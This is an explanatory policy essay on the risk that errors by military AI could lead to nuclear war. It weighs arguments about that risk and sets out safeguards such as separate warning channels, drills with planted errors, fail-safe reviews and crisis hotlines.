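Even if military AI makes serious errors, there are good reasons to think the risk of one causing a nuclear war in any one year is low. Many things have to go wrong in succession, leaders are extremely reluctant to use nuclear weapons, and people have caught the dangerous errors so far. However, each of these reasons is weaker than it looks.

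The number of steps in the chain shows little about how likely nuclear use is, because an analyst can divide the same events into any number of steps. An event with a 12.5 per cent chance is just as likely when it is described as three steps with a 50 per cent chance each. An AI error can also cause harm in several ways, including through a false alarm, a forged document or an attack on the wrong site. If five separate routes each carried a risk of 1 in 10,000 a year, the total risk would be about 1 in 2,000 a year.

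Leaders' reluctance is probably the most important protection, and no state has used a nuclear weapon since 1945. The example already accounts for this reluctance by assuming that 19 out of 20 armed clashes stay non-nuclear. But leaders' restraint depends on what they believe is happening. Ford argues that the United States, Russia and China could all consider using nuclear weapons in response to a severe enough conventional attack, despite China's promise never to use them first. Russia's 2024 guidance mentions conventional aggression that creates "a critical threat" to its sovereignty or territorial integrity. False intelligence could persuade a leader that an enemy had launched such an attack. Fear of nuclear war may also do little to stop an officer from approving a conventional operation that seems to carry no nuclear risk, such as boarding a ship.

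The record of caught errors is too short to establish that the risk is very small, though it is reassuring. Williams and colleagues collect several lists of nuclear close calls. One counts 24 between 1956 and 2016, while the analyst Bruno Tertrais finds only three cases since 1945 in which leaders very seriously considered nuclear use. None ended in nuclear war. If all 24 were independent tests with the same risk, their safe outcomes would show, with 95 per cent confidence, only that the chance of nuclear war was below about 12 per cent per close call. Three safe outcomes would show only that it was below 63 per cent. Most of these cases also predate modern AI, so they are weak evidence of how well people catch its errors.

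### Comparing AI with the process it would replace

A further objection is that the current process is also dangerous. Ford argues that AI should be judged by whether it would improve on what a president has now: a limited menu of prepared attacks and a few minutes to choose. A president who wanted to spare certain targets might be unable to get a revised plan in time. AI could draft one quickly and estimate how many civilians it would kill, which might leave more room for moral judgement.

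Austin Long, a former strategic stability official at the Joint Staff, makes a similar case for missile warning in the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026). He thinks the risk of a false alarm from AI is probably modest compared with the risk from the existing semi-automated system. This is his judgement, and he gives no error rates for either system. He is more cautious about AI that advises a president. He thinks putting the president's printed handbook of options on a tablet would change little, but he sees more risk at each step towards a system that recommends what to do.

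A comparison of errors with and without AI has to include how often people catch each kind. Suppose that, without AI, staff make 0.3 serious errors a year and their colleagues miss 5 per cent of them. AI reduces the human errors to 0.1 a year but adds 0.2 of its own, and staff miss 10 per cent of the AI errors. The total number of errors is the same, but the number nobody catches rises from 0.015 to 0.025 a year. If staff caught AI errors as often as human ones, the number of uncaught errors would not change, and if AI also reduced the total, it would make the process safer.

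Lin (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, rejects a single verdict on AI and suggests judging each use separately, as part of a country's whole nuclear posture. He considers a use less risky if:

- mistakes would do little harm
- companies already use AI for something similar
- people have enough time to review the output
- they can compare it with a clear right answer
- the rest of the system works without it
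- an independent mechanism can limit the damage if it fails.

Predicting when a part will wear out meets most of these conditions, while deciding within minutes whether a rival intends to attack meets almost none. Ford's planning tool falls in between. Engineers could test its damage estimates in advance, but a president would have little time to question a new plan.

Ford also thinks the greater danger lies in conventional war, because AI is much better suited to picking effective targets than to predicting how a frightened leader will react to losing them. The comparative argument is a good reason not to ban AI from nuclear systems altogether, but it does not resolve the concern about conventional war. Peters (2026), in *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons*, wants the Pentagon to use language models to study how wars escalate, but he thinks the risks of reducing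 human involvement in launch decisions probably outweigh the benefits.

### Where each safeguard acts

A safeguard that halves the chance of any one step halves the risk of the whole chain. Safeguards that act late in the chain also protect against crises unrelated to AI.

| Safeguard | Where it mainly acts | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Visible sources and independent checks | Catching the error | Staff time and slower reports |
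| Separate warning channels | Catching the error | Duplicate work and some missed connections between data |
| Drills with planted errors | Catching the error | Exercise time and the need for separate test systems |
| Limits on automated action | Military action | Slower attacks and missed targets |
| Fail-safe reviews and risk assessments | Preventing and catching errors | Delay, scarce specialists and wider access to secrets |
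| Crisis communication | Armed clash and nuclear use | Disclosure of sensitive information |
| Postures that allow more time | Nuclear use | Less ability to launch promptly |

A state can adopt most of these measures alone. Lin thinks acting alone is the realistic course, because no government could verify a rival's promise to limit military AI. Arms Control Today's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) is more hopeful about cooperation and calls for security agreements that turn the principle of human control into working safeguards.

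### Visible sources and separate warning channels

Visible sourcing means that every claim from an AI system keeps its original evidence, date and confidence score, along with a label identifying it as AI-generated. A general who reads that missiles have left their base can then open the original image instead of relying on a summary. An independent check means also looking for evidence the system did not use. This works for checking a ship's cargo or a launcher's location, but no document can settle what a rival leader intends, so Lin considers judgements of intent a poor use of AI.

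American forces have adopted part of this in Maven's new checks, but they have no single standard for verifying AI-generated information. The main drawback of a full check is the time it takes. If each one takes ten minutes, checking 300 claims a day would take 50 hours of work, so a command would have to reserve full checks for claims that could lead to military action.

For missile warning, the equivalent is to keep the two-sensor rule and officers' direct access to each sensor's data. It is not publicly known whether new AI systems will preserve both.

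Lin argues that in the 1979 false alarm, an AI system combining all the warning data would almost certainly have classified the test data as a real attack, because a realistic simulation supplies everything such a system would check for. That would be true of a system that received only the simulated data. But the satellites and radars were working and detected nothing, so a system connected directly to them might have detected the conflict, as the officers did. The case therefore supports keeping separate channels more clearly than it supports keeping AI out.

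### Drills with planted errors

Exercises with planted decoys, false reports or stale records measure how people and software perform together. Participants in the Federation of American Scientists' 2026 roundtable considered this more useful than testing the model alone. They described AI models as "spiky", meaning very good at some tasks and unexpectedly bad at others, so staff need to learn where a particular system fails.

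The evidence that training helps is limited but encouraging. West Point cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as civilians, though their training may not have been the reason. NATO's 2025 experiment with fabricated recordings was a drill of this kind, but no armed force is publicly known to run such tests regularly on nuclear decision support.

A useful drill needs many planted errors. If staff catch five out of five, their true miss rate could still be as high as 45 per cent. They would have to catch about 30 in a row to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that they miss fewer than one in ten. Commanders would also need to run drills on separate computers, because test data that got into a live system caused the false alarm of 1979.

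### Limits on automated action

A limit on automated action stops software from turning an assessment directly into an attack. Lin gives the example of a future AI system with authority to attack satellites that guide conventional weapons. If those satellites also served the enemy's nuclear forces, the enemy might think a nuclear attack was beginning, even though the AI had no connection to nuclear command. One safeguard would be to require a senior officer's approval for any attack on satellites, warning radars or command posts. This approval would add little protection unless the officer knew what else the target was used for.

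The Federation of American Scientists also proposes "firebreaks" to keep tools from gradually spreading into more dangerous work. For example, an agency that bought a model to sort satellite images could not use it to recommend nuclear targets without new review, testing and authorisation.

The Senate committee's draft defence act for 2027 would add some limits of this kind, while the Pentagon's acceleration strategy pushes in the other direction. Stricter limits would slow attacks and sometimes let a mobile target escape. These drawbacks are easier to accept if the limits apply to a short list of sites with possible nuclear roles than if they apply to every target in a war.

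### Fail-safe reviews and risk assessments

A fail-safe review is a comprehensive, independent and regular examination of how a state's nuclear weapons could be used by accident, without authorization or because of a mistaken belief. Reviewers could, for instance, follow one claim from a satellite image to the president's conference and record each point where someone might drop its source or confidence score. The Nuclear Threat Initiative wants all nuclear-armed states to conduct reviews that cover AI. It argues that older reviews relied on assumptions that may no longer hold, including that systems behave largely as designed and that engineers can test them adequately.

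In 2022 the United States announced an independent review of its nuclear weapons, command systems and attack warning. In the survey by Williams and colleagues, the median expert thought that such reviews in every nuclear-armed state would cut the risk of nuclear catastrophe by 20 per cent, and the median superforecaster thought 10 per cent. They put the chance that all these states would conduct one at only 15 and 7 per cent respectively. Doubters said that states already review their own systems and that accidents account for much less of the risk than deliberate use.

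A risk assessment is narrower and examines one proposed system before it enters service. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons* recommends a common American standard covering false model outputs, over-trust by users and resistance to attack. Strategic Command would write the standard with other defence and nuclear agencies and apply it with the Pentagon's AI office. The proposal would also bring AI specialists into the Nuclear Weapons Council, which approves trade-offs in modernising American nuclear forces.

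There is no public evidence that the Pentagon has adopted this framework. The 2026 roundtable found that testing was falling behind the development of new uses. Money is unlikely to be the main obstacle, since the modernisation programme will cost at least $1.7 trillion over 30 years. The harder problems are delay, secrecy and a shortage of people who understand both AI and nuclear operations.

### Crisis communication

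If an AI error has led to military action, a government can still try to explain that the action was a mistake. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) cites researcher Chris Meserole's warning that it would be exceedingly difficult to calm a situation in which a rival had mistaken an AI accident for aggression. Governments usually settle such misunderstandings by discussing evidence, which is harder if the side at fault cannot establish why its software acted as it did. Detailed logs would help, but showing them to a rival could expose military secrets.

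Washington and Moscow have had a hotline since 1963, and the new US-China channel for AI incidents might serve a similar purpose. A proposed system called CATALINK would connect the leaders of all nuclear-armed states through an encrypted network built to survive physical damage and cyberattacks. Unlike existing hotlines, it would let several leaders talk together.

A network of this kind was the most popular policy in the survey by Williams and colleagues. The median expert thought it would cut the risk of nuclear catastrophe by 25 per cent, but gave it only a 15 per cent chance of adoption. The median superforecaster expected a 15 per cent cut and gave it a 10 per cent chance of adoption. These estimates are opinions about an untested system. Some participants pointed out that governments have left existing hotlines unanswered and could use a new one to spread false information.

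### Postures that give leaders more time

The other safeguards work better if a leader has time to use them. One participant in the Federation of American Scientists' roundtable argued that slow human communication can itself prevent escalation, because it leaves time for diplomacy and second thoughts.

Lin notes that a country without silo missiles would have no need to launch them before an incoming strike landed, so a false warning would be less dangerous. He takes no position on whether to scrap them, and the United States is replacing its own. A less drastic option is to keep the missiles but drop the plans to launch them promptly, though that might weaken deterrence. Either change would reduce the risk of nuclear use more after a false missile warning than in a regional war, when a president would probably have more time to decide anyway.

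Requiring a second official to approve a launch would also slow the decision and add another person who could question the evidence. In the survey by Williams and colleagues, the median estimate was that ending the president's sole authority would reduce the risk by only 10 per cent among experts and 3 per cent among superforecasters. Eight per cent of experts and 11 per cent of superforecasters thought it would increase the risk, because the United States might respond too slowly in a crisis or its threats might become less credible.
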